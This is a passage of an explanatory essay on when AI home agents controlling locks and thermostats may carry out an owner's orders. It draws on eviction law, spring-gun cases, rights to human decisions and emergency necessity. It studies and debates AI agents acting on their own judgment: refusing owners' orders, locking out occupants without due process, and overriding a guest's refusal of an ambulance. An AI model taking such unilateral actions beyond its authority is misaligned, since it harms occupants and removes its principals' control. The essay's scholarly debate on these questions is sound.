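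The proposal concerns future agents as competent as human experts at any computer task. They think the case for it is strongest for agents that exercise government power, partly because legal immunities often protect officials from being sued, and they are unsure when to require law-following agents elsewhere. They also give criminal, constitutional and basic tort law priority over more specialised rules. Eviction law is hard to place in this order, because illegal eviction is a crime in England, whereas the remedies that Crenshaw describes in North Carolina are civil. A tenant locked out at midnight is in much the same trouble in both places, so the seriousness of the act seems a better guide than the branch of law that forbids it.

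The agent would also need a way to decide what the law is. If it relied on its own interpretation, a strange one could leave someone homeless. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignores improper influences on the ruling, such as whether evidence could be hidden. For the same reason, Daniel's fear of courts should not affect the prediction.

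Law-following AI is still a new idea. More than forty scholars discussed it in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) don't claim a consensus. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats the question of why AI agents should be law-abiding as the starting point of a new field, legal alignment. It also recalls a prediction, which has not come true, that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone found a credible way to make them safe. Developers therefore can't count on customers to demand law-following agents, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect there may be a market for AI henchmen.

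### What an owner may do about a tenant

The instrument argument applies only if Maya may change the lock, and if Daniel is her tenant, she usually may not. North Carolina law has banned self-help eviction, meaning removal without the required court process, since 1981. A landlord has to use summary ejectment, which is fast for litigation. The table follows the UNC School of Government's *As the Summary Ejectment Case Turns* up to the judgment, and Cisarano's *A Judgment for Possession Is Only Step 1 in Summary Ejectment Cases* after it.

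| Step | Who acts | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The landlord files it, on the ground of unpaid rent, staying past the end of the lease, breach of a condition that ends the lease, or criminal activity | Starts the case |
| Summons | The clerk sets a hearing, and the sheriff delivers the papers or posts them on the door | Hearing within seven days, not counting weekends and legal holidays; papers at least two days before it |
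| Hearing | The landlord proves the case to a magistrate, even if the tenant stays away | Usually a decision the same day |
| Appeal | The tenant may ask for a completely new trial | Ten days |
| Writ of possession | The landlord requests it from the clerk and pays $55 in fees | After the ten days, if nobody appeals |
| Removal | The sheriff tells the tenant when to expect him, then removes the tenant and his belongings | Within five days of the writ |

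The ten-day wait alone rules out removing Daniel "by tonight". The landlord does not remove anyone herself at any point in the sequence. Cisarano compares a landlord who wins in court and then lets herself in to someone who holds a winning lottery ticket and steals the jackpot. Maya still has duties after the removal. If she asks the sheriff to lock the door with Daniel's things still inside, Daniel has seven days to collect them, or five if they are worth less than $500. An automation that blocked all his later attempts to get in could therefore put Maya in breach of the law even after she had won in court.

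A home agent could still do much of this work, such as calculating dates, filling in the complaint for Maya to sign, and reminding her to request the writ. Its authority to go further is doubtful. According to Pierce Law Group, a North Carolina law firm, an agent with actual knowledge of the facts may sign the complaint, but this doesn't give a non-lawyer a general right to represent the owner in court. The rule was presumably written for human agents, who can be questioned about what they know.

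A tenant whom a landlord wrongly removes can either get the home back or end the lease, and can also claim damages. The eviction statute, reproduced in USLegal's *How Does a Boyfriend Evict the Mother of His Children*, limits damages to actual losses and excludes compensation for distress. The triple damages in *Myers* came from a separate law on unfair trade practices.

In England the landlord normally gives the notice required for the type of tenancy, applies to a court for possession, and then leaves enforcement to court-appointed bailiffs. Shelter England's *What is illegal eviction?* explains that depriving a residential occupier of their home without following the correct process is a crime, even if nobody uses force. A court can fine or imprison the offender, or the local council can impose a financial penalty if it is satisfied beyond reasonable doubt that someone committed the offence.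 The council's maximum penalty is £40,000 for offences committed from 1 May 2026 and £30,000 for earlier ones. The landlord may also have to repay rent, lose the right to let property, and pay the occupier damages.

In both legal systems, existing rules against lockouts cover door codes. Shelter England's examples of illegal eviction include changing the locks while the tenant is out and refusing to let him back in, and deleting his only code does both. The City of Chicago's *Know Your Rights* counts disabling a lock, or any other act that makes the home inaccessible, as a lockout. Terms.Law's *Tenant Illegal Lockout Self Help Eviction Demand Letters* (2025), from a commercial legal site, specifically mentions changed gate codes and deactivated key fobs. The result might differ if Daniel also had a metal key that still worked, because he could get in. Similar rules apply to the thermostat.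 In England, cutting off a service to make an occupier leave can amount to illegal eviction, and depriving him of services he reasonably needs can be harassment.

The owner can't avoid these rules by having someone else act, either. In England, the landlord, the landlord's agent or "any other person" can commit the offence. In British Columbia, landlords may not lock tenants out even during an eviction. The Government of British Columbia's *Landlord access to rental units* requires at least 24 hours' written notice before a landlord or the landlord's agent enters.

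Software does make it harder to decide whose intentions and beliefs matter. Shelter England's advice to police describes the offence as deliberately and unlawfully depriving someone of their home. If Maya said only "get Daniel out" and the agent chose to delete his code, she could argue that she never intended a lockout, and the agent can't be imprisoned. The law also provides a defence for anyone who had reasonable cause to believe that the occupier no longer lived there. If Daniel is in hospital and the agent infers from three weeks of empty camera footage that he has moved out, it is unclear whose belief a court should examine. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest judging an AI agent by what it does, without needing to prove a guilty mind. On that approach, a law-following agent would avoid removing occupiers without due process, whatever anyone intended.

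### Lodgers, guests and former partners

An owner has more power over people with less right to be in the home. In England, a lodger who shares living space with a resident landlord is usually entitled to reasonable notice but not a court order, so Maya could lawfully change the code once the lodger's notice had run out. Tonight his agreement is still running, and he has protection against a sudden lockout. Shelter England's definition of a residential occupier includes people who live somewhere under a licence, which is permission to occupy that falls short of a tenancy.

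The guest has the weakest claim of the people Maya let in. Someone who came for a weekend has no contract and probably falls outside the English definition. But a guest can become a tenant without either person noticing. In *Trespass vs. Ejectment*, Welty (2011) imagines a man who has lived in his girlfriend's North Carolina apartment for several months. He is not on the lease and pays no rent, but he buys most of the groceries and does his share of the chores. If she asks him to leave and he refuses, whether he is trespassing depends on whether he is a guest or a tenant.

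Courts have struggled with the same question. In North Carolina, summary ejectment is available only in a "simple" landlord-tenant relationship. The UNC School of Government's *Special Rules for Summary Ejectment Actions* describes the state's courts as steadfastly refusing it to other owners, and lists live-in lovers who have fallen out among the people who try to use it. In *Bradley v. Tapia* (2021), however, the court of appeals allowed a man to remove his ex-girlfriend that way. She claimed that they had been business partners in the house, but the court held that she was his tenant. The decision is unpublished, so it doesn't bind later courts. No earlier North Carolina case had dealt with this kind of shared occupancy between romantic partners, so an AI agent asked to predict the ruling would have had very little precedent to rely on.

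*Squatters Beware* (Crenshaw, 2025) reports that police may hesitate to arrest an occupant for trespass when it isn't clear whether he is a tenant, especially if he argues that he lives there. Under a new North Carolina law, from 1 December 2025 an owner or authorised representative can file a complaint for the expedited removal of an unauthorised person (Crenshaw, 2025). Four hours after the occupant receives the judgment, the owner may dispose of anything left behind, according to NC REALTORS (2026), a trade body. Staying on in breach of the order is a crime.

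This law helps the defender, since it shows that legislators can give owners quick remedies. But after the owner complains, an official must still decide before the person is removed. The law also seems a poor fit for Welty's boyfriend, because the dispute is about his legal status.

### When the account holder is the wrong person to obey

The instrument argument also assumes that whoever gives the orders has the right to give them. Maya holds the account, but the lease may be in Daniel's name. In *Bradley v. Tapia* the court awarded the house to the man, but if the woman had installed the smart lock, its app would have put her in charge and let her remove him.

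Domestic abuse is the most serious version of this problem. An abuser who controls the account can watch who comes and goes, read activity logs, and listen through devices. He can make the house too hot or cold, switch lights on and off at night, or set off alarms, all of which disturb sleep and can bring back earlier trauma. He can use a smart lock to limit his partner's ability to leave the house or get back in, and a video doorbell to threaten her visitors from miles away. He can still do this after moving out if nobody has removed his access. Disabled people face a further risk because the person who controls the devices may also be their carer.

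Much of this knowledge comes from survivors and the people who support them. Support workers encourage survivors to log each incident and look for patterns in the time of day or in what else was happening, such as a court hearing or a visit to the children. This evidence is useful for showing what abusers can do with ordinary products, but not how many homes are affected, because it leaves out people who never sought help or never realised that someone else was operating the thermostat. A survivor without access to the account may also be unable to tell a malicious act from a faulty device. Academic research adds little evidence of how common the problem is, since the review by Chen and colleagues found few household cases.

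The abuse that survivors and support workers describe also involves a person using an app, or a routine he set up in advance. A home agent could make this abuse easier, because the abuser would no longer have to think of each step. He could say that he wanted his partner to stay in tonight and leave the method to the software. This is an inference from what the products can do, since there is no record of how often it happens.

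The same devices also protect people. A camera can warn a survivor that someone is at the door and record an ex-partner breaching a court order. A smart bulb can light a room before she walks into it. If Maya is the survivor and Daniel is the man the court has ordered to stay away, an agent that refuses to cancel his code puts her in danger. But an abuser might type the same instruction and call his partner dangerous. Taking away an abuser's account isn't always safe either, because losing remote control can make his behaviour worse.

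### Limits on owners or limits on machines

A defender can accept all of this and reply that it does not count against the view. Locking out a tenant is wrong whether Maya does it with software or by hand. Making a home too cold for a partner to stay in is abuse with or without a smart thermostat. These cases limit what owners may do, and the view does not imply that an AI may do more than its owner may. They do not show that Maya must act by hand when she is within her rights.

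The reply is sound within limits, but it makes the view much more modest. If "may" means "may lawfully", the agent has to refuse some of Maya's orders, so it is no longer like a key. The defender has then accepted much of what O'Keefe and colleagues propose. He must also accept that if the other adult is a tenant, the agent may help Maya with notices and court forms but may not lock the tenant out, because Maya herself has no right to do so.

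His position is stronger when the person is actually a guest. Maya may end the visit and stop the guest's code from working. If she may delete the code through an app, it is hard to see why it would be wrong to delete it through an agent. But her right to end the visit doesn't settle whether the guest should leave tonight.

The harder problem is that what Maya may do depends on facts that she reports herself. People who act for an owner can often check such facts. A locksmith can ask for proof of address, and the manager in *Myers* could have asked how the court cases had ended. Both have a reason to ask, because they may have to pay if the owner is lying. A home agent could ask the same questions, but it has nothing to lose by accepting a poor answer. The defender's reply therefore works best where somebody else has already checked the facts, as the judge has in the ex-partner's case. It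 works worst for a man like Welty's boyfriend, because nobody can say whether he is a guest without first hearing how the couple has lived.

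## The view that a human must make the decision

On the third view, a human must hear how Maya and Daniel have lived, and the agent must wait for that person's decision before taking any consequential action. The step where the agent waits is called a human decision point.

The view leaves open which person must decide. It could be Maya, a magistrate, or perhaps a friend whom both of them trust. The arguments for the view support different choices, and one argument rules out Maya, however carefully she thinks.

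### Someone who can answer for the act

If Daniel spends the night on a bench because the agent deleted his door code, he will want to know who is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines able to learn make this question hard to answer. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. He thought that neither can predict a learning machine's behaviour, even in principle, so neither can fairly be blamed for it. In his view, society could either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

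In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) used this gap to argue that armies should not use weapons that kill people without leaving anyone who can justly answer for the deaths. He reasoned that if an autonomous weapon did something we would call a war crime if a soldier did it, neither the programmers nor the officer who sent it out would have made that choice, because the programmers built the weapon to make its own choices. He added that punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

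Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, replies that the military already shares out responsibility through the chain of command. A home has nothing like it. Nobody supervises Maya, and the company that made her agent does not know about Daniel.

The responsibility gap in a home is still smaller than the one Sparrow describes. If Maya tells the agent to delete Daniel's code at six on Friday, she is responsible for the lockout. The gap appears only if she says "get Daniel out by tonight" and the software chooses to use the radiator to do it. Legislators could close that gap too by making account holders liable for everything their agents do, or Maya could agree in advance to take the blame.

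But either solution could leave Daniel in a cold bedroom without anyone having thought about him. Having someone to blame doesn't ensure that a person made the decision, so the argument needs another step to show that a human must decide. The best candidate is fairness to Maya, since it seems harsh to blame her for a choice she never saw and could not stop. If she is going to answer for the cold bedroom, the agent should ask her before it turns the heating off.

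### Someone who can show mercy

Another argument is that Daniel is entitled to have his case considered by someone who understands how frightening and humiliating it is to be forced out of a home. Having a thermostat reading and a calendar does not give the AI an understanding of what a night outdoors is like.

Philosophers have mostly developed this idea in the debate about war. Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect*. A reply with the same title (2016) summarises his case as the claim that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for enemy soldiers, or even convey disrespect. The reply denies that this distinguishes them from weapons that armies already accept. A shell fired from ten miles away conveys no respect for its target either. The same is true of an ordinary bolt on Maya's front door, which people don't consider disrespectful.

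Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a set of rules, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their argument and Sparrow's argument about responsibility, because both incoherently assume that a machine can make real decisions but cannot be responsible for them. It argues that software can be responsible if it really makes decisions, and that otherwise the decisions belong to the people who built it and use it.

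That objection is fairly convincing against claims about what goes on inside a machine, but the argument from mercy does not depend on them. To show mercy is to impose less than one is entitled to. If Daniel is an overstaying guest, Maya has the right to end his visit, so she is the one who can let him stay until morning. Her agent could follow a rule against lockouts after ten at night, but that leniency would come from whoever wrote the rule. If the agent acts while she is asleep, she never learns that she could have shown mercy, even if the software understands Daniel perfectly.

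### The spring-gun cases

Two centuries ago, judges faced a simpler version of this problem with spring guns, which are firearms fixed in place and wired to go off when somebody opens a door or walks into a tripwire. The owner decides in advance to shoot an intruder and is usually somewhere else when the gun fires.

In 1820 an English court held in *Ilott v Wilkes* that a trespasser who knew there were spring guns in a wood could not sue for his injuries after he trod on a wire and set one off. The decision caused an outcry, and seven years later Parliament made it an offence to set such guns with intent to kill or cause grievous harm. The law made an exception for guns protecting a dwelling house at night.

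In *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), the Court of Common Pleas allowed a man injured by a spring gun to recover damages from the garden owner who had set it. The defendant grew valuable tulips in a walled garden about a mile from his house. After thieves took flowers and roots worth more than £20, he set the gun there with wires about fifteen inches off the ground. The plaintiff went in to retrieve a stray peafowl, did not see the wires and had no warning of the gun. Mr Justice Burrough observed that the owner could not even have taken the plaintiff into custody if he had been there, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". Chief Justice Best relied mainly on the lack of warning, reasoning that a hidden gun cannot deter anyone, so its purpose must have been to injure.

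The Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971) concerned an empty farmhouse owned by Edward and Bertha Briney, who lived several miles away. It had been broken into for about ten years, although they had boarded the windows and posted signs. In June 1967 they tied a shotgun to a bed and wired the trigger to the bedroom doorknob. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, but Bertha persuaded him to lower it to the legs. A month later Marvin Katko broke in looking for old bottles and fruit jars. When he opened the bedroom door, the gun fired and he lost much of his lower leg, including part of the bone.

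Katko admitted he had no right to be there and had pleaded guilty to larceny. A jury still awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the court upheld the verdict. It reasoned that the law values human life and limb above property, and that an owner may not use a device to inflict harm that he could not lawfully inflict in person. One judge dissented because he thought the jury should first have decided whether the Brineys meant to shoot an intruder or only to frighten one. Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set any such trap that can cause serious injury, whatever it protects.

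*People v. Ceballos* (1974) was a criminal case decided by the Supreme Court of California. Don Ceballos lived above his garage. After a theft, and later signs that someone had tried to force the garage doors, he mounted a loaded pistol inside and wired it to fire if one of the doors opened. Two days later, while he was out, two unarmed boys aged 16 and 15 came back to the house. The older boy removed the lock with a crowbar and pulled the door open, and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon.

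Ceballos argued that he could have shot Stephen himself, so he was entitled to have the pistol do it. Some courts had accepted this argument, but the Californian judges refused to apply it in criminal law. They said it would make an owner's guilt depend on luck, because he sets the same trap whether a murderer or a child later opens the door. They added that Ceballos would lose even if it applied, because nobody was at home, so the burglary threatened no one's life and he could not lawfully have shot Stephen. They also said that deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion", whereas an owner who is present may realise that he doesn't need to shoot.

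All these cases involve guns, and deleting a door code will not maim anyone. Bohlen and Burns (1926), in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, show that the severity of the injury matters. Courts allowed barbed wire, spiked railings and broken glass on walls, even though these can't distinguish one climber from another. The injuries are slight, people can see the danger or know to expect it, and no owner can patrol a whole boundary. Because courts allowed these barriers, Bohlen and Burns doubted that the common law had a general rule against doing indirectly what one may not do directly.

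A smart lock that stays shut when a stranger tries the handle works like a fence. Locking out Daniel, who lives there, is different because he is using the entrance that Maya gave him. Bohlen and Burns knew of no case in which an owner had put a dangerous barrier across a prepared entrance, but they thought the owner should be liable unless she had warned the people allowed to use it. A locked door is not dangerous in itself, but being locked out in freezing weather may be. If we apply their approach, the case for having a human decide at the time is stronger the more harm a lockout could do, though good warning weakens it.

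### A device that can tell a burglar from a firefighter

The California judges worried about children, police officers and firefighters. They had reason to, since the Iowa opinion cites a Virginia case in which a spring gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop. A home agent with a camera could avoid most such mistakes, at least in daylight and when the person is in uniform.

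Bohlen and Burns name three abilities that a person has and a fence or gun lacks: telling a lawful visitor from an intruder, choosing a suitable degree of force, and giving a warning just before using it. A home agent can attempt all three, and might do better than a frightened owner in the dark. It can compare a face with stored pictures, turn on a light instead of calling the police, and give a warning through the doorbell.

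They also discuss a puzzle about honest mistakes. An owner who shoots a harmless visitor may escape liability if he reasonably took the visitor for a dangerous burglar, and so may a guard he employs. In *State v. Green* (1921), a South Carolina court refused this excuse to a man who had left a spring gun in an empty house, even if the circumstances would have misled him too if he had been there. The court reasoned that an owner who is present must actually believe he is in danger. This protects innocent people, because he may see through appearances that would mislead most observers.

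In *Green*, an innocent visitor who is mistaken for someone else is protected by the chance that somebody will notice the mistake. If software noticed such mistakes more often than people do, the visitor would be safer with the software, and the objection about mistaken identity would no longer hold. Tests, preferably in ordinary hallways with bad lighting, would be needed to establish whether such software exists.

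However, two of the three cases did not involve mistaken identity, since Katko and Stephen really were breaking in. Even if a camera had recognised them as burglars, the owners would still have been in the wrong, because the response was far out of proportion to the crime. Better software can also help with this, by issuing a spoken warning instead of firing a gun.

A better camera could recognize firefighters by their uniforms, but it would help much less with Daniel, because a tenant looks exactly like a guest and even courts have struggled to tell them apart. The objection about luck in *Ceballos* also applies to her. If she tells the agent to remove whoever is in the spare room, whether she has broken the law depends on whether that person is a tenant, which neither she nor the agent has checked.

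The argument from mercy still holds too. Even if the agent correctly finds that Daniel is a guest, that his visit is over, and that locking him out would be lawful and proportionate, Maya might have relented if she had seen him asleep on the sofa with his shoes on.

Meyerowitz (2019), in *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, treats *Katko* as a guide to security robots. The Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection* goes further than the courts did. It proposes that no force from a robot or drone at the border should count as reasonable, even when an officer has complete control of the device, so a human decision would not be enough to make force acceptable. The household equivalent would be to give home agents no access to residents' door codes, which is easier to check than whether Maya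 thought about a decision before tapping to approve it.

### Someone who acts in the public's name

Even a careful and merciful Maya may lack the authority to decide. In *The Case Against Privatization*, which concerns prisons and mercenaries, Dorfman and Harel argue that private bodies cannot carry out some of the state's decisions, however skilled they are. On their view, when a private guard locks a cell exactly as the court ordered, his act matches the order, but the state has not carried it out. That matters because punishment is supposed to express public condemnation of a crime, and a company's employee cannot condemn anyone on the public's behalf. In *Against Privatization as Such* (2015), they add that privatization does political harm by separating citizens from the decisions made for them and weakening their sense of shared responsibility.

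Their argument is about punishment and war, so it doesn't directly cover removing a tenant, but it can be extended to do so. When a sheriff comes to the door after a court hearing, he shows Daniel that a public body settled the dispute and that Maya didn't win just because she controlled the lock. If her agent locked him out one minute after the judgment, the outcome might be the same, but it would look and feel like her victory.

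The ex-partner's case is different because Maya's agent doesn't need to execute the court's order to stay away. It only has to keep her own door shut, while the police and the courts remain responsible for condemning a breach. The argument has little force in the guest's case. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, defines privatization as the transfer of something the state typically provides, which doesn't include ending a guest's weekend visit.

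In *Debating privatization*, Heath rejects arguments that condemn privatization in principle. He thinks some privatizations since the 1980s were good and some bad, and that a reasonable person will judge them case by case. A defender of public authority could accept this about railways and still think forcing people out of their homes is different.

A larger limitation for the view discussed here is that the argument supports only the claim that an official must decide. It rules out Maya acting by hand as firmly as it rules out her software, and it gives little reason to reject a machine run by the court itself. To show that a human must decide, its defenders also need the arguments about responsibility and mercy.

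### The case for a better decision

The arguments so far assume a thoughtful human, but real people get tired, hold grudges and judge strangers by their accents. Everyone who set a spring gun had exercised discretion and chosen to shoot. Edward Briney explained that he set his "because I was mad and tired of being tormented".

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Aziz Huq examines the possible justifications for such a right and finds each inadequate, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024). He argues that people should instead have a right to better decisions, whether made by humans or machines. For machine decisions, he favours a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated" decision. Predictions are well calibrated if events happen about as often as predicted. If a program gives each of a hundred tenants a 70 per cent chance of paying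 their arrears, about seventy should pay.

Much about this household supports Huq's side. Maya is a party to the quarrel, so no court would let her judge it. She may have been drinking, or she may be the abuser. She may treat two lodgers with the same arrears differently because she likes one of them, without knowing that this is why. A developer can check software for this kind of bias by giving it the same case a thousand times and changing only the lodger's name, but nobody can run that test on Maya. If the software is unfair, the developer can correct it in every home at once. At midnight, when the courts are closed, Daniel may have no protection in the house except a program that refuses to lock him out.

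Insisting that a human make the decision can also be a way to avoid scrutiny. Officials have long cited "judgement" instead of explaining their decisions, and a landlord who wants to exclude families with children would much rather have discretion than have to record the reasons.

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reject the premise of such arguments, that human decisions are so bad that replacing or assisting people with machines must be an improvement. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the usual comparison between humans and machines leaves out. This seems right about the guest on the sofa, but it is less persuasive about a simple question such as whether a notice period has ended, where emotion mostly adds error.

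Popular support does not show that a human must make the decision either. Shany (2023) studies how people have justified new human rights, including the right to a human decision. His criteria are moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. He presents them mainly as a description of how rights have won acceptance, so a right could meet them and still be a bad idea. The Regulatory Review suggests that the public may in time stop preferring human decisions and demand decisions by AI.

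Huq's proposal is hard to apply in the home because a developer can calibrate a program only against known outcomes, and nobody records which lockouts were justified. Often there is no single fact to record, because the question is whether Daniel deserved another night. The proposal also concerns decisions by the state, which should not favour any of the people before it, whereas the home agent's job is to serve Maya. A right to a better decision might therefore count against letting present home agents decide.

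The two sides are also more compatible than they look. If people are sometimes cruel and software sometimes misreads situations, the agent could refuse some of Maya's orders and still need her decision before it acts. Daniel would then lose his code only if Maya and the agent agreed. This arrangement would be worse for someone who needs quick protection from him.

### Deciding and carrying out

Including a person in the process does not make the decision a human one. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses Nevada's plan to speed up rulings on unemployment benefits. Software reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim. At least one human referee reviews each recommendation and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they revise the document and the agency investigates the discrepancy. The plan was meant to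 cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

A referee with five minutes can check that a ruling is coherent, but can hardly weigh the evidence in a long transcript. The referee can agree just by signing, while disagreeing requires a rewrite and starts an investigation. Some referees will still decide for themselves, but others will simply approve the machine's decision, and the claimant won't be able to tell which happened from the signature.

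By contrast, a sheriff who removes a tenant doesn't need to reconsider the case, because a magistrate has already heard it. The third view requires that a human make the decision, but not that the same person carry it out. An eviction would fail this requirement if software made the ruling and the sheriff only enforced it.

The spring-gun owners show the opposite arrangement, in which a person decides and a machine carries out the decision. Ceballos decided that somebody would be shot, without deciding to shoot Stephen in particular. Maya is in the same position if she set up a rule months ago and it locks Daniel out tonight. Her choice counts only if it is about him and the current circumstances.

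Suppose instead that the agent works out a plan and sends her an approval prompt asking her to allow or refuse the next step. If the prompt is only "Remove Daniel's passcode?", she learns what the step is but not that he is out, that it is freezing, or that he claims to have a lease. She makes the decision only if she has those facts, has time to consider them, and can refuse without trouble. Experiments are needed to find out whether people in her position actually consider such facts.

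### The law in late 2026

Several laws now give people some right to a human decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, where legislation authorises it, or where the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that the law offers no way to judge the quality of this human review.

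In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a person sign off on them. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A letting agency whose staff always follow the software's advice could face the same argument.

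None of this normally applies in Maya's own home, because the GDPR does not cover a person's purely personal or household activities. In 2014, however, the same court held that this exemption did not cover a man's security camera, because it also filmed the public street. The regulation also still applies to companies that supply the means for household processing, including the maker of Maya's agent. But if Maya lets the agent delete a guest's code, Article 22 probably gives the guest no claim against her.

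Britain relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so a person's token approval is not enough. The exemption for household use of personal data remains in place.

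Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, override their output, stop them and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. These duties do not apply yet. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers credit scoring and public benefits, but not an ordinary private landlord's decision to end a tenancy. The duties on users exclude people acting in a personal, non-professional capacity.

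Colorado and California have rules closer to Daniel's problem because they name housing. Colorado's AI statute, as passed in 2024, covered automated decisions about providing or denying housing and let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it in 2025 while they argued over changes, so the original text is a better guide to what they wanted than to a landlord's present duties. In California, covered businesses must comply with the privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making from January 2027. They must give notice and usually let people opt out, or else offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

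California's rules also define human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision, so a referee who only signs would not qualify.

| Rule | A landlord running a letting business | Maya in her own home, with a guest |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Bound | Normally exempt |
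| UK rules after the 2025 Act | Bound, with more freedom to automate | Normally exempt |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Only for listed high-risk uses, and not yet | Exempt |
| Colorado's 2024 statute, as passed | Bound if doing business in the state | Not bound |
| California's rules, from January 2027 | Bound if large, with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, or if trading heavily in personal data | Not bound |

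The lodger is hard to place in this table. He lives in Maya's household, which suggests that the exemption applies, but he also pays her rent, which makes it doubtful that her dealings with him are purely personal. A tenant of a large company has the best claim to a human decision under these laws, and eviction law already protects him with a court hearing. The guest has neither protection, so the agent will stop and ask a person before locking him out only if somebody designed it to.

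## The view that the AI may act alone to protect someone

On the fourth view, a home agent may act alone to protect someone, because asking a person first works only if somebody answers in time. Suppose smoke is filling the spare room at three in the morning while Daniel sleeps there and Maya is on a flight. If the agent waits for Maya's permission to call the fire brigade, Daniel may die.

Defenders can point out that human rescuers don't need permission either. Under English common law, a man who drags a stranger out of the path of a car commits no wrong, even if he isn't a relative, a doctor or an official, because the need to act justifies what he does. If a home agent hears someone fall and nobody else is awake, it may be the only thing in the house that can call for help.

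But the need to protect someone can justify several quite different acts, and the law limits each of them.

### A former partner at the door

Suppose Daniel is Maya's ex-partner. At two in the morning he is at the front door with a code that she forgot to cancel, and the court order requiring him to stay away is still in force. Maya is asleep. The agent suspends the code, so the door stays shut.

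This view rests on defence of others, the legal principle that generally lets anyone use reasonable force to protect another person from an attack. Keeping a door closed is hardly force at all. The attack must be imminent, meaning under way or about to start. Daniel at the door in the middle of the night comes much closer to this than Daniel seen on a doorbell camera three streets away. The response must also be proportionate to the danger. The agent may turn on the porch light, wake Maya and call the police, but it may not lock Daniel in the porch until they arrive.

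If Daniel has no right to live there, the agent hardly needs the order to justify keeping the door shut. The order matters more if he used to live there or still owns part of the house. In England, a non-molestation order forbids someone from harassing or threatening a former partner, and breaching it without a reasonable excuse is a crime. An occupation order decides who may live in the home, and can exclude an owner. Judges sometimes make an initial order before hearing from the other side, and orders can expire or allow exceptions, such as collecting children on Saturdays.

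The agent therefore needs the text of the order, not just Maya's description of it. If the order expired in August and Daniel has since moved back in, the agent would be locking out a resident. It should wake Maya whether or not the order is still in force, and once she is awake it has no reason to keep deciding alone.

### A guest who said "no ambulance"

Now suppose Daniel is the weekend guest. He feels dizzy after dinner, says "no ambulance" and goes to lie down. An hour later he is on the floor and doesn't respond when the agent speaks to him.

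Here the defender relies on the doctrine of necessity. English common law allows someone to help a person without consent if it is impracticable to communicate with that person and a reasonable rescuer would do the same in the person's best interests. Necessity does not justify acting if a more suitable person is available and willing to help, so if Maya is downstairs, the agent should fetch her. It also does not justify going against the person's known wishes, provided the person was able to form them rationally.

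Daniel did express a wish, but he was talking about feeling dizzy. He may have wanted to avoid a fuss or, in the United States, a large bill. Just as his consent to a hallway camera didn't cover a lockout, his refusal may not cover lying unconscious on the floor. English law also treats an advance refusal of life-sustaining treatment as binding only if it is written, signed and witnessed, and states that it applies even if life is at risk. Without such a refusal, urgent treatment in an emergency will almost always be in the person's best interests, according to the official code of practice cited in the College of Policing's *Mental capacity*.

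Calling an ambulance is also different from treating him. The agent should tell the call handler what he said, and if he has signed a valid refusal, the paramedics can read and respect it. If the agent has misunderstood him and doesn't call, nobody can correct the mistake.

The agent should do no more than the emergency requires. A surgeon who operates on an unconscious accident victim may do only what the patient reasonably needs before he can be consulted. Likewise, the agent may unlock the door for the crew, but it has no reason to message Daniel's family about his drinking.

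If Daniel is sitting up with chest pain and says "no ambulance" again, the defender can no longer appeal to necessity, because the agent can communicate with him. A competent adult may refuse treatment even if the refusal could kill him.

### Protecting people from themselves

The ex-partner's objection carries little weight because he is the source of the danger, and Maya presumably wants protection from him. But the guest with chest pain is both the person in danger and the person who objects, so calling an ambulance against his wishes would be paternalism.

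In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill thought that an official or any passer-by could seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky, only he can judge whether crossing is worth it, so other people may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, is delirious, or is too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

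Philosophers now distinguish soft paternalism, which protects people from choices they make through ignorance or confusion, from hard paternalism, which overrides choices they understand. Mill's passer-by is an example of soft paternalism, but an agent that called an ambulance for a clear-headed guest who understood the danger would be practising hard paternalism.

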